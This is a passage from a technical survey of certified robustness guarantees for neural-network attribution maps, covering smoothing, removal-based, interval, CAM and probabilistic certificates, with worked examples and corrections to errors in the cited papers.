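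| MNIST | 784 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

### The error in the cosine formula

To get from the shift to a cosine, Wang and Kong use

cosine ≥ ‖m(x)‖/√(‖m(x)‖² + a²)

This formula gives the cosine after a shift at right angles to m(x), which is not the worst case. Suppose that m(x) = (1, 0) and a = 0.5. A shift of (0, 0.5) turns the map by 26.6°, for a cosine of 0.894. A shift of (−0.25, 0.433) has the same length but also shortens the map, and turns it by 30°, for a cosine of 0.866. The formula is wrong because this cosine is below its lower bound of 0.894.

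The mistake is in the last step of the appendix proof. Wang and Kong correctly differentiate the cosine with respect to the angle θ between the shift and m(x). Their equation has its minimum at cos θ = −a/‖m(x)‖, but they give cos θ = 0. The earlier steps, including the bound on the shift, are sound. Replacing the formula with √(1 − a²/‖m(x)‖²) repairs the theorem.

If the printed bound is T, the correct bound is √(2 − 1/T²). A printed bound of 0.9 becomes 0.875, and 0.8 becomes 0.66. At 0.707 the corrected bound is zero, and printed bounds below that give no guarantee.

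This removes all the lower bounds Wang and Kong report for fixed perturbation sizes. On MNIST with a perturbation of 0.5, the printed cosine for an ordinary network rises from 0.30 at r = 0.5 to 0.51 at r = 3.5. The highest value, 0.64, comes from a network they trained to keep its attribution maps stable. On ImageNet the values run from 0.17 to 0.30, and all the reported values on both datasets are below 0.707. The table above leads to the same conclusion without using the reported values, because every perturbation in these tests was 0.5 or larger.

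### The missing bound on the base map

The paper also reports certified radii for cosines of 0.9 and 0.8. These radii depend on G, but Wang and Kong do not give its value. They use Integrated Gradients and call it well bounded because the sum of its scores is bounded. But positive and negative scores can cancel, so a bounded sum does not limit the map's length.

For Integrated Gradients, G = (1 + r)L is valid if the network has Lipschitz constant L and the pixel and reference values lie between 0 and 1. Each score is the difference between a pixel and its reference value, multiplied by an average gradient, and the noise can increase that difference to at most 1 + r. To use this G, the certifier has to prove a value of L.

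The printed radii cannot come from a valid G. For an ordinary network on MNIST, with r = 3.5 and a required cosine of 0.9, the reported radius is 0.403. Even if the smoothed map were as long as the longest base map, the printed formula would allow only 0.077, and the corrected one 0.069. To reach 0.403, the smoothed map would have to be 3.7 times as long as the longest base map, which is impossible for an average. (The statement of the radius formula also omits a square root that appears in its derivation.)

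The same problem affects the reported noise radii. For a cosine of 0.9 under a perturbation of 0.5, Wang and Kong calculate a radius of r = 74.6 for an ImageNet image. The corrected calculation gives a radius of at least 350, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 in every colour value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would obscure most of the image.

Wang and Kong checked their bounds by attacking 200,000 images for each setting and found no violation. This is weak evidence because the attack tried to reduce the top-k overlap rather than the cosine. They also plotted the gap between bound and attack on CIFAR-10 to show that the bound is tight, but the plot includes only the 200 out of 10,000 images with the smallest gaps.

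Uniform smoothing had mixed results as an empirical defence. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.5, it raised the top-k overlap under attack from 47% to 53% for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. On a network trained with the attribution penalty of Chen and colleagues, it lowered the overlap from 71% to 67%.

The paper includes a comparison with center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's method for models with structured outputs. On MNIST, center smoothing guaranteed only that the cosine was at least −0.21 for a perturbation of 0.1. For a perturbation of 0.5, the lower bound was almost exactly −1, which is vacuous.

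### Methods that remove features

SHAP works like occlusion and RISE, by removing features instead of taking gradients, so all three give stable maps if the model's output is stable. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn this into a bound that applies to the base map, without any smoothing:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ (removal factor) × (summary factor) × ‖δ‖

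Here φ(x) is the map at x. The removal factor depends on what the method puts in place of a missing feature:

| Removal rule | Replacement for the missing features | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | fixed values, such as zeros or averages | L |
| Marginal | values drawn from the data, ignoring the features that remain | L |
| Conditional | values that go with the features that remain | L + 2Bκ |

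L is the model's Lipschitz constant and B is the largest size of its output. The constant κ limits how fast the distribution of replacement values can change as the remaining features change. (The paper writes M for κ.)

The summary factor depends on how the method combines the predictions. A Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, averages the effect of adding a feature to every subset of the other features. A Banzhaf value does the same but gives all subsets equal weight. Occlusion only compares the full input with the input that lacks one feature. For these three methods, the factor is 2√n, where n is the number of features. RISE averages the predictions in which the feature is present, without subtracting anything, and its factor is √n.

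Under the baseline and marginal rules, the replacement values are the same for x and x + δ, so each prediction moves by at most L‖δ‖. A Shapley value averages differences between two predictions, so it moves by at most 2L‖δ‖. The map contains n of these scores and therefore moves by at most 2√n L‖δ‖. Features can also be groups of pixels. An MNIST image divided into patches of 4 × 4 pixels has 49 features, so 2√n = 14.

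When the model outputs a probability, every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so no two maps can be more than 2√n apart. The bound improves on this limit only if L‖δ‖ is less than 1, regardless of the number of features. The same condition applies to occlusion, Banzhaf values and RISE.

A factor that grows with √n is unavoidable in general for occlusion, because all n scores contain the same full prediction and a change in it moves every score. This factor can be removed for Banzhaf values. Lin and colleagues show that the Banzhaf rule is the least sensitive in a broad class when changes in the predictions are measured by their sum of squares over all subsets. Their main theorem doesn't use this result because it starts from the largest change in any one prediction. A random subset contains half of the squared perturbation on average, and combining this with their result gives a bound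 of √2L‖δ‖ for exact Banzhaf values under the baseline and marginal rules. For the 49 patches, this is about a tenth of the 14L‖δ‖ bound.

Averaging a model's probability over Gaussian noise added to the input gives a Lipschitz constant L of at most 0.40/σ for any network. With σ = 0.2 and a perturbation of 0.03, L‖δ‖ is at most 0.06. The limit for the 49 patches is then 0.84 for Shapley values and 0.085 for Banzhaf values. The resulting map explains the smoothed model, and each prediction in the calculation must be averaged over its own set of noisy inputs.

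### Correlated features

The conditional rule avoids unrealistic inputs, but its bound can be much worse. For two standardised Gaussian features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives κ = 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, κ = 5.0 at 0.99, and an infinite κ at 1.

The infinite value arises because they use total variation to measure the change in the replacement values. This is a more basic cause than the loose inequality in their proof, which they give as the reason. When one feature determines the other, the replacement is a single value, and total variation reaches its maximum whenever that value moves, however slightly. It is better to measure how far the replacement value moves. In the Gaussian case it never moves further than the feature that determines it, so the removal factor is at most √2L, even for perfectly correlated features.

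### What the experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on a logistic regression with four features, two of them identical, where L is easy to calculate. The largest change they observed in the Shapley values was always below the bound and grew in proportion to L, as predicted. But their perturbations were random rather than adversarial, and the bound was loose. With the coefficients that generated the labels, L is about 1.5, so the bound is vacuous for perturbations longer than about 0.7. The tests used perturbations of length up to 2.

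On neural networks, they tested only the theorem's practical implication, that reducing L should help. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, on wine-quality data and three image datasets. More weight decay made the maps change less under random perturbations. It had little effect on accuracy except on the largest images, where strong weight decay lowered it. They did not compute L for these networks, so the experiments contain no certificates. They note that a global Lipschitz constant makes the bounds conservative and suggest local versions. Probabilistic versions, which need the constant to hold only for most pairs of nearby inputs, are another option.

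### When the model changes

Lin and colleagues also bound how far the map can move when the input stays the same and the model changes from f to f′:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ (summary factor) × (largest difference between the two outputs)

If compressing a model changes its output by at most 0.01, the Shapley map over 49 patches moves by at most 0.14. For Banzhaf values, the sum-of-squares argument lowers this bound to 0.02.

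The removal rule determines which inputs the two models' outputs must agree on. Under the conditional rule, they must agree only on inputs that can occur in the data. Under the baseline and marginal rules, the limit of 0.01 must hold for all inputs, including the unrealistic mixtures these rules create, so comparing the models on a test set cannot establish that it holds.

In an experiment with the four-feature data, one model had the coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and the other had (0, 5, 3, 1). Since the first two features were always equal, both models gave the same output on all real data. With conditional removal, their Shapley maps were almost identical. With baseline or marginal removal, the maps could be far apart, because removing only one of the two equal features creates inputs for which the models give different outputs.

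Two models can give identical outputs on all the data used for certification and still have different gradient maps. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in the weight on a feature that is zero throughout these data. The outputs match because the feature is always zero, but the gradients differ at every input by the size of that weight. A method that replaces the feature with values from the data would give both models the same map, because the replacement is also always zero.

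## Computing bounds from the network's weights

Methods that use the network's weights can bound changes in the base map directly, without noise, sampling or a confidence level, whereas smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies an averaged map. However, weight-based methods support only certain kinds of layers, and their guarantees weaken quickly as networks grow.

The certificates below for linear regions, gradient intervals and class activation maps are proven. The last approach, which uses the curvature of the score at the input, is only an approximation.

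### The distance to the edge of a linear region

Many networks consist of linear layers separated by ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. A linear region is a set of inputs over which no unit switches on or off. Within a region, the network is a linear function of its input, so the gradient of each class score is constant. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, certify that the gradient map stays constant up to the edge of the region that contains the input.

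Let z_j be the value that enters unit j, and ∇z_j its gradient with respect to the network's input. Within the region z_j is linear, so the unit switches at the flat surface z_j = 0. The nearest of these surfaces sets the certified radius:

R = minimum over all units j of |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖₂

The formula for a deep unit stops being valid once an earlier unit switches, but no unit switches within R.

A network with two inputs and two units shows how this works:

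z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

z₂ = 4x₁ − 3x₂

S = max(z₁, 0) + max(z₂, 0)

At (0.5, 0.5), z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.5, so both units are on. The gradient is (3 + 4, 4 − 3) = (7, 1), and the normalised map is (0.875, 0.125). Both ∇z₁ and ∇z₂ have length 5, so the two surfaces lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.1, and R is 0.1. The nearest point on the closer surface is (0.42, 0.56). Just beyond it, the second unit is off, the gradient is (3, 4), and the second feature has the higher score.

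For the ℓ∞ norm, the certifier divides |z_j| by the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z_j, a formula that Lee and colleagues credit to Croce and colleagues. In the example, the formula gives 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071.

The guarantee covers the gradient of a fixed class's raw score. Gradients of probabilities can still change inside the region, and so can any map that multiplies the gradient by the input.

Computing R requires the gradient of every unit, and running back-propagation once per unit is slow. Lee and colleagues freeze all units in their current state, which makes the network linear, and feed it a zero input and one input for each feature. Subtracting the zero-input result from each of the others gives all the gradients. This was about 12 times faster than back-propagation when they trained on MNIST with R-related penalties.

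The penalty discourages large unit gradients and unit values close to zero. It enlarged the regions of a four-layer network considerably:

| Training | Accuracy | Median ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 0.030 | 0.43 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a one-level change in the intensity of one pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 0.004. The standard network's median radius is smaller than that. With the stronger penalty, the median radius covers a seven-level change in one pixel.

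Larger regions can make gradient maps less informative, which accuracy does not measure. With the stronger penalty, some regions contained images of both a 1 and a 7. The gradient map for a given class is then the same for both images, so it cannot show what distinguishes them.

The radius R tends to be very small in a large network because every unit adds another surface that can limit it, even if crossing that surface would hardly change the map. Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on photographs with about 268,000 input values each. Computing R for these photographs would have required a cluster of graphics processors, so they searched for the largest gradient change they could find instead. Their penalty reduced the median of this change by only about 6%.

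### Intervals for the gradient

Interval bounds can continue past the edge of a linear region. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute a range for each entry of the gradient that holds for every input in a box. The procedure has three steps:

1. Starting from the range of each feature, compute the range of values that can enter each unit, layer by layer.
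2. Convert each range into a range for the unit's derivative. For a ReLU unit, this is 1 if the values are all positive, 0 if they are all negative, and anything from 0 to 1 if the range includes zero.
3. Multiply the derivative ranges by the weights, working backward from the output to the input.

The cost is about that of four forward passes. Applied to the two-unit network above, the procedure gives:

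| Change allowed per feature | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Gradient, feature 1 | Gradient, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 0.65 to 1.35 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 7 | 1 |
| ±0.10 | 0.30 to 1.70 | −0.20 to 1.20 | 3 to 7 | 1 to 4 |
| ±0.15 | −0.05 to 2.05 | −0.55 to 1.55 | 0 to 7 | −3 to 4 |

In the first row, neither unit can switch and the gradient is exact. In the second row, the gradient can move from (7, 1) to (3, 4) at worst, a distance of 5. The angle formula from the previous section turns this into a guaranteed cosine of at least 0.71. (That route is safer than the cosine recipe in the appendix of Wicker and colleagues, which calls for the largest possible denominator but then selects the smallest.)

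The third row shows where intervals lose information. The gradient for feature 1 could reach 0 only if both units were off, but no input in the box turns both off, so the gradient's true minimum is 3. The procedure does not account for this because it treats the two units as independent.

### How the intervals widen with depth

This loss builds up from layer to layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), which bounds classifier outputs in the same way, attributes the buildup to replacing the set of reachable values with an enclosing box after each layer.

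Suppose a network repeats the following two layers, with a ReLU after each:

first layer: s = a + b, t = a − b + 1

second layer: a = (s + t − 1)/2, b = (s − t + 1)/2

The second layer undoes the first, so a and b come out unchanged. If both start between 0.4 and 0.6, they stay there however many pairs of layers follow. The computed intervals double in width with every pair:

| Layers | True range of a and b | Computed interval |
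|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

The network computes the same linear function with four layers as with six. If the score is the final value of a, its true gradient is (1, 0) throughout the box. With four layers, every computed interval is positive and the gradient bound is exact. With six layers, the last interval includes zero, so the bound has to cover the case where the final unit is off. The backward pass then starts from a derivative between 0 and 1 and widens that range in the same way, ending with −1.5 to 2.5 for the first feature and −2 to 2 for the second. These ranges are too wide to rank the features.

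Some methods give tighter bounds than intervals. Wicker and colleagues mention mixed-integer programming, which can eventually find the exact range, but its running time grows exponentially, so they chose intervals to handle larger networks.

The printed backward pass has two errors that an implementation needs to correct. It swaps the minimum and the maximum, and one of the four products it lists for multiplying two intervals is wrong. For matrix products, Wicker and colleagues use a simpler formula based on the centre and half-width of each interval. They describe it as exact except when one interval is centred on zero, but for two intervals from 1 to 3 it gives −1 to 9, while the exact range is 1 to 9. The formula is still sound, because its result always contains the exact range. Comparing the four products gives a tighter bound with little extra computation once training is over.

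### Networks trained to have certificates

Because the interval calculation is differentiable, Wicker and colleagues could add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. This pushes the network towards being linear around each training example. Their networks were small, and the price in accuracy varied widely:

| Dataset | Input values | Network | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
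| Adult, German Credit | tabular data | two layers of 256 units | none |
| MNIST | 784 | fully connected and convolutional | about 2% per 0.01 of training radius |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 784 | convolutional | 3% |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 2,352 | convolutional | 5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 2,352 | convolutional | 20% |

On the medical images, Wicker and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and tested with 0.025, which is about six intensity levels in every pixel. Over 2,352 values, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.2. Intervals have an advantage here because smoothing certificates do badly under the ℓ∞ norm. Only the networks trained with the interval penalty had useful certificates at this radius. The standard PneumoniaMNIST network resisted attacks well, but they could not certify it, which suggests that loose intervals were at least part of the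 reason.

Smaller perturbations are easier to certify. On MNIST at a radius of 0.0125, a plain penalty on gradient size also produced some certificates, because gradients that are all small cannot differ by much.

The similarity measure makes the image results weaker than they sound. Most are targeted certificates, which prove that an attacker cannot bring the map close to a chosen target. The targets were 20 masks with a 5 × 5 block of ones near a corner of the image, and a map counted as close if its mean squared error from the target was at most 0.04. For the fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues certified that no input at all could produce a map this close to a target.

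Mean squared error depends on the scale of the gradient. For a 28 × 28 image, a map that highlights exactly the chosen block, but with scores of 3 instead of 1, has an error of 0.13 and counts as safe, while a map of zeros has an error of 0.03 and counts as a successful attack. As printed, the certificate does not rule out a map that highlights only the corner. Rescaling the maps before comparing them would fix this, but the certifier would have to prove bounds for the rescaled maps.

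Their untargeted test on MNIST is also lenient. A map passes if the worst-case change is at most twice the length of the original gradient. The text and the figure caption define the change differently, but under either definition a map could almost completely reverse direction and still pass.

The credit experiments used a more natural criterion, under which an attack succeeded if it moved gender into the five highest-scored features. Again, only the interval-trained networks had certificates.

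### Small changes to the weights

The same calculation also works when the weights vary within ranges. Wicker and colleagues let each weight W vary between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W| and bound the gradient at a fixed input for every resulting model. Few other certificates cover manipulation of the model at all.

If every weight and bias in the two-unit network changes by up to 2.5%, neither unit can switch off at (0.5, 0.5). Each path from input to output multiplies two weights, so its contribution can change by about 5%. The gradient stays between 6.65 and 7.35 for feature 1 and between 0.65 and 1.35 for feature 2. The gradient for feature 2 can change by 35% because it is the difference between two larger numbers. Feature 1 still has the higher score throughout these ranges.

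Wicker and colleagues certified medical-image networks against weight changes of 2.5%, using the same corner masks as targets. The guarantee applies to one input at a time. It might cover rounding the weights to save memory, if the rounding is fine enough, but it excludes most retraining. A weight of 0 cannot change under this definition, so the guarantee also excludes adding a new connection. Larger changes to the model need other protection, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that some classifier beyond the certified range can always corrupt the map.

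The largest networks they report handling are convolutional, with just over half a million parameters. They could not handle VGG16, a standard image classifier, because the intervals became too wide. Their method also excludes pooling and batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

Some more recent verification work produces explanations without bounding attributions. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) select the pixels most likely to change a prediction from one class to another, such as from a stop sign to a 60 km/h sign. They then prove that limited changes to those pixels cannot raise the second class's score above the first's, a guarantee that concerns only the prediction.

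### Class activation maps

A class activation map (CAM) is easier to bound than a gradient because it needs only a forward pass. It is a weighted sum of the feature maps f_k in the last convolutional layer:

M = Σ_k w_k f_k

where w_k is the weight that connects feature map k to the predicted class. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, take lower and upper bounds on every f_k from an existing verification tool, CNN-Cert. For the lower bound on M, they combine positive weights with the lower bounds and negative weights with the upper bounds. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the two features lie in the ranges 1.0 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, the score lies between 1.5 and 2.0.

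The top k pixels are certain to stay the same if the smallest lower bound among them is at least as large as the largest upper bound among the rest. A relaxed version guarantees only that they stay in the top k₂, for some k₂ larger than k. It compares the same lower bound with the (k₂ − k + 1)th largest upper bound among the rest, because at most k₂ − k other pixels can then overtake any of the original ones.

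Gu and colleagues find the certified radius by binary search between 0 and 1. The printed algorithm has its two branches swapped, so it returns 1, the full pixel range, when the test fails at every radius it tries. A correct version raises the lower end of the range after each success and returns the lower end. The published radii are far below 1, so the experiments evidently used the correct version.

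The test network had four convolutional layers with 8 to 16 filters each, and it classified 48 × 48 images of German traffic signs with about 92% accuracy. For one "no entry" sign, the top 15 pixels of the CAM had a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.0009. On a 0-to-1 scale, that is less than a quarter of one intensity level, so no other ordinary 8-bit image lies within the radius. An attack of size 0.002, half a level, replaced one of the 15 pixels.

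For 200 images of two kinds of sign, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified radius. The plot leaves out nine images with a ratio above 20, where the attack had probably failed to find a small perturbation. A factor of five suggests that the proof is reasonably tight for this network and that most of the weakness is in the map itself. Gu and colleagues found that the certified radius and the smallest successful attack both rose with the gap between the scores at ranks k and k + 1, and they suggest choosing k where this gap is large.

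Each certificate took about a minute to compute. The guarantee applies to the attribution map for the class the network originally predicted. It does not ensure that the predicted label stays the same, although the certified radius for the label was almost always larger than the one for the map.

### Curvature at a single point

*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* estimates how fast the map changes at the input and extrapolates. For a gradient map, this rate comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. If ξ is the largest singular value of H, the most by which it can stretch any vector, the bound is

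‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ ξ‖δ‖

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the simplest version multiplies the right-hand side by √n.

The theorem assumes that the attribution map is a linear function of the input throughout the ball. This is rarely true of a real network, so the bound is an approximation. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, which would make the bound zero too. The paper therefore replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, so the result describes the modified network.

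The approximation can fail badly, as the two-unit example shows. With softplus units of sharpness β = 10, ξ at (0.5, 0.5) is 1.66, so the bound for a perturbation of size 0.1 is 0.17. Moving to (0.42, 0.56) changes the gradient by 2.47, about 15 times the bound. At the starting point the second unit is almost fully on and the curvature is low, but the perturbation moves the unit to where the curvature is highest.

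The paper's bounds held for more than 10 million attacked images, which is some evidence that the assumption works for the networks tested. An appendix includes a constant factor to cover the error in the linear approximation, and a certifier would have to prove a value for that factor.

In their 2024 paper, Wang and Kong themselves call the earlier method approximate and criticise its "strict assumptions and heavy computations". They say it assumes a locally linear network, which is not quite right, since such a network would have a constant gradient map and there would be no change to bound.

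The Hessian for an ImageNet image has about 23 billion entries, which take up 90 gigabytes at single precision. Standard numerical methods can estimate ξ without storing the matrix, so the greater obstacle is probably that a valid bound needs the largest ξ anywhere in the ball. Proving an upper limit on that value is hard for a deep network because the intervals widen, as they do when bounding the gradient directly.

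## Guarantees for feature masks and for most perturbations

Several guarantees are called "stability" guarantees but do not limit how far an attribution map can move under attack. Some ensure that a model's prediction from its most important features stays the same. Others concern the map or its quality but hold only for most perturbations.

| Guarantee | What stays fixed | What may change | Covers the worst case? |
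|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stability | model, input, selected features | which other features become visible, up to r of them | yes |
| Abductive explanation | model, values of the selected features | values of all other features, within a stated range | yes |
| Soft stability | model, input, selected features | up to r other features, revealed at random | no |
| Probabilistic Lipschitzness | model, attribution method | a pair of nearby inputs drawn from the data | no |
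| Trust region | model, one explanation | inputs in a box around the original | only with high probability |
| Conformal certificate | model, attribution method | a new input from the same source as the calibration data | no |

### Revealing more of a masked image

People often turn an attribution map into a mask that shows the highest-scored features and hides the rest. If the mask is a good explanation, the model should make the same prediction from the visible features alone, and revealing a few more should not change it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a Vision Transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but predicted an axolotl when one more patch was visible.

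A mask is incrementally stable with radius r if the prediction stays the same whichever r or fewer hidden features are revealed. To guarantee this, multiplicative smoothing replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's class probabilities over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ.

Suppose someone reveals one more patch. With probability 1 − λ the random mask hides it again, and the classifier sees exactly what it saw before. Only a share λ of the random masks can give a different output, so each class probability moves by at most λ. After r patches, the leading class can have lost λr and its closest rival can have gained λr. The certified radius is therefore

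r = (g_A − g_B) / 2λ

where g_A and g_B are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes for the masked image.

If an image has 64 patches, λ = 1/8, and the smoothed classifier gives "goldfish" 0.72 and "axolotl" 0.16 on the masked image, the radius is 0.56/0.25 = 2.24. Revealing any two patches therefore cannot change the prediction, but revealing three might.

Xue and colleagues average over 64 masks, arranged so that each patch is visible in exactly 8 when λ = 1/8. The proof holds even though the patches are not masked independently, because it uses only the probability that each single patch is visible. The average is exact, so the guarantee does not need a confidence level. With independent random masks, an exact average would require all 2⁶⁴ of them. Gaussian noise would not work here, because adding it to the mask makes the hidden patches partly visible.

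The radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is 4 patches in this example. A smaller λ raises this limit but gives the classifier fewer patches to work with. With 16 selected patches and λ = 1/8, it receives an average of two at a time. Xue and colleagues also certify the reverse case, which starts from the full image and hides up to r unselected patches. There the classifier receives eight patches on average, which helps explain why these radii were larger in their tests on 2,000 ImageNet images.

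Together, the two guarantees could cover every choice of visible patches, but each would need a radius of 24, and so a λ of at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive a third of a selected patch on average.

Xue and colleagues tested two image classifiers and a language model, RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on masked inputs. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet-50 and less for the two transformers. When they attacked 250 images, the radii that survived often covered up to half of the patches, far above the 6% that the formula allows at λ = 1/8. SHAP tended to need the fewest features for a stable mask and the plain gradient the most, but Xue and colleagues do not consider the differences decisive.

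### A stable mask with an unstable map

The toy model from the first section, S = max(3x₁, 3x₂), shows why mask stability does not limit how far the attribution map can change. At (0.51, 0.50) the top feature is x₁. If we hide x₂ by setting it to zero, the score is 1.53 and the answer is "yes". Revealing x₂ leaves the score at 1.53, so the mask that shows only x₁ is perfectly stable. At (0.50, 0.51) the mask that shows only x₂ is just as stable. The two points are 0.014 apart, but their masks have no feature in common.

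Conversely, revealing another feature can change the answer even when no perturbation can change the map. Let S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with "yes" when S exceeds 1. The gradient map is (0.6, 0.4) at every input. At (0.5, 0.5), x₁ alone gives a score of 1.5 and the answer "yes", but revealing x₂ lowers the score to 0.5 and changes the answer to "no".

### Letting the hidden features vary

An abductive explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction will stay the same however the other features vary within a stated range, such as an ℓ∞ ball. The guarantee does not cover attackers who can change the fixed features.

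*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) finds such sets with linear bounds computed from the network's weights. It first looks for features that can safely vary. It adds up the most that each feature could contribute to a rival class's score, because features that are harmless separately may change the prediction together. Suppose the bound puts the rival 1.0 behind when nothing varies, and four features could add at most 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The last three can then vary together, since they add at most 0.9, and the first must stay fixed.

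The paper reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. But each explanation is a set of features for one input, and a slightly different input may have a different set.

### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure the share of enlarged masks that preserve the prediction, instead of requiring all of them to do so. Their stability rate τ_r is the probability that the prediction stays the same under a mask drawn uniformly at random from those that reveal at most r more features than the original.

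Estimating this rate is simple and needs no smoothing:

1. Draw N enlarged masks at random. For each, first choose how many features to add, with a probability proportional to the number of masks of that size, and then choose the features.
2. Run the classifier on each masked input.
3. Report the share of predictions that match the original one.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) masks is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, this requires 150 masks, whatever the size of the network or input. Reducing ε to 0.01 with the same δ requires about 15,000.

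A second theorem is presented as certifying "hard" stability, the kind that Xue and colleagues prove, when all N predictions match. It needs only ln δ/ln(1 − ε) masks, or 22 in the same setting. But the name is misleading, because the theorem proves only that at most a fraction ε of the enlarged masks change the prediction, not that none do.

### When 99% of perturbations are safe

The images in these experiments have 196 patches, of which the mask shows 49 and hides 147. Suppose that one hidden patch changes the prediction whenever it is visible, and that the others are harmless. At radius 1 there are 148 masks, counting the original, and 147 of them are safe, so the stability rate is 99.3%. But an attacker who can choose which patch to reveal can change the prediction every time.

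The sampling algorithm could easily miss that patch. The probability that 150 random masks all avoid it is (147/148)¹⁵⁰, or 36%. At this radius, it would be better to try all 148 masks, which takes slightly less computation and determines the worst case exactly. At radius 2 there are 10,879 masks, which is still feasible for an important decision, and at radius 3 there are about 530,000.

A soft guarantee does not cover some perturbations even when the stability rate is known exactly, whereas the confidence level of a smoothing certificate accounts only for the chance of an unlucky noise sample.

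For small changes to pixel values, the worst case can be rarer still. For example, the gradient map of a full-size ImageNet image might flip when the image crosses a flat boundary that an attacker can reach with half of the permitted perturbation. Because the image has 150,528 values, a random perturbation of the full permitted length moves it towards the boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of only 1/388 of that length. Crossing the boundary would take a movement of 194 standard deviations, so random testing would practically never find the flip.

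### How the two radii compare

Jin and colleagues report that their algorithm certifies more than multiplicative smoothing does. Smoothing can certify at most two added patches at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8, while the stability rate remains informative at much larger radii. Their algorithm also applies to the original classifier, which keeps its accuracy. The two guarantees differ, however, because the smoothing radius covers every choice of patches. On RoBERTa, smoothing was sometimes competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical, not adversarial, and may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

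A high rate at r = 10 is no evidence about small additions, because there are far more ways to add ten patches than to add one. About 93% of the masks sampled at that radius add exactly ten, and practically none add one or two. At r = 100, the typical sample adds about 74 patches, because the number of combinations peaks there. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious definition, which computes a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest.

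On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart on text.

Smoothing that randomly keeps at least half of the features raised the stability rate in most tests, with little loss of accuracy. In support of this, Jin and colleagues prove that if the unsmoothed model has a stability rate of at least 1 − Q/γ, the smoothed one has a rate of at least 1 − λQ/γ. Here γ is the distance to the decision boundary, and Q measures how strongly the added features can interact with the output. The theorem holds γ fixed, but smoothing usually makes a classifier less confident. If λ = 1/2 also halves γ, the bound does not improve.

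### Nearby inputs drawn from the data

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, return to changes in the map itself. A model f is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constant L, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for at least a share 1 − α of the pairs that lie within distance r of each other, when both points come from the data distribution. They define astuteness in the same way for an attribution method, as the share of nearby pairs whose maps differ by no more than a set multiple of the distance.

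Their theorems imply that if the model satisfies the condition with constant L, Shapley and occlusion maps should change by at most 2√n L‖x − x′‖ for about the same share of pairs. Lin and colleagues derive the same factor for every pair when L holds everywhere. For RISE the factor is √n, but Khan and colleagues prove it only for α = 0.

The probabilistic versions have a gap, because these attribution methods run the model on inputs with missing features, and such inputs may never occur in the data. Suppose two features always lie between 1 and 2, and the model outputs 0 for every real input. When the second feature is set to zero, the model outputs 1 if the first exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The model is constant on the data, so it satisfies the condition for any L with α = 0, yet the occlusion score of the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 when the first crosses 1.5. This example contradicts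 the occlusion result, which Khan and colleagues state without any extra assumption. For Shapley values, they do assume that the data distribution includes masked inputs.

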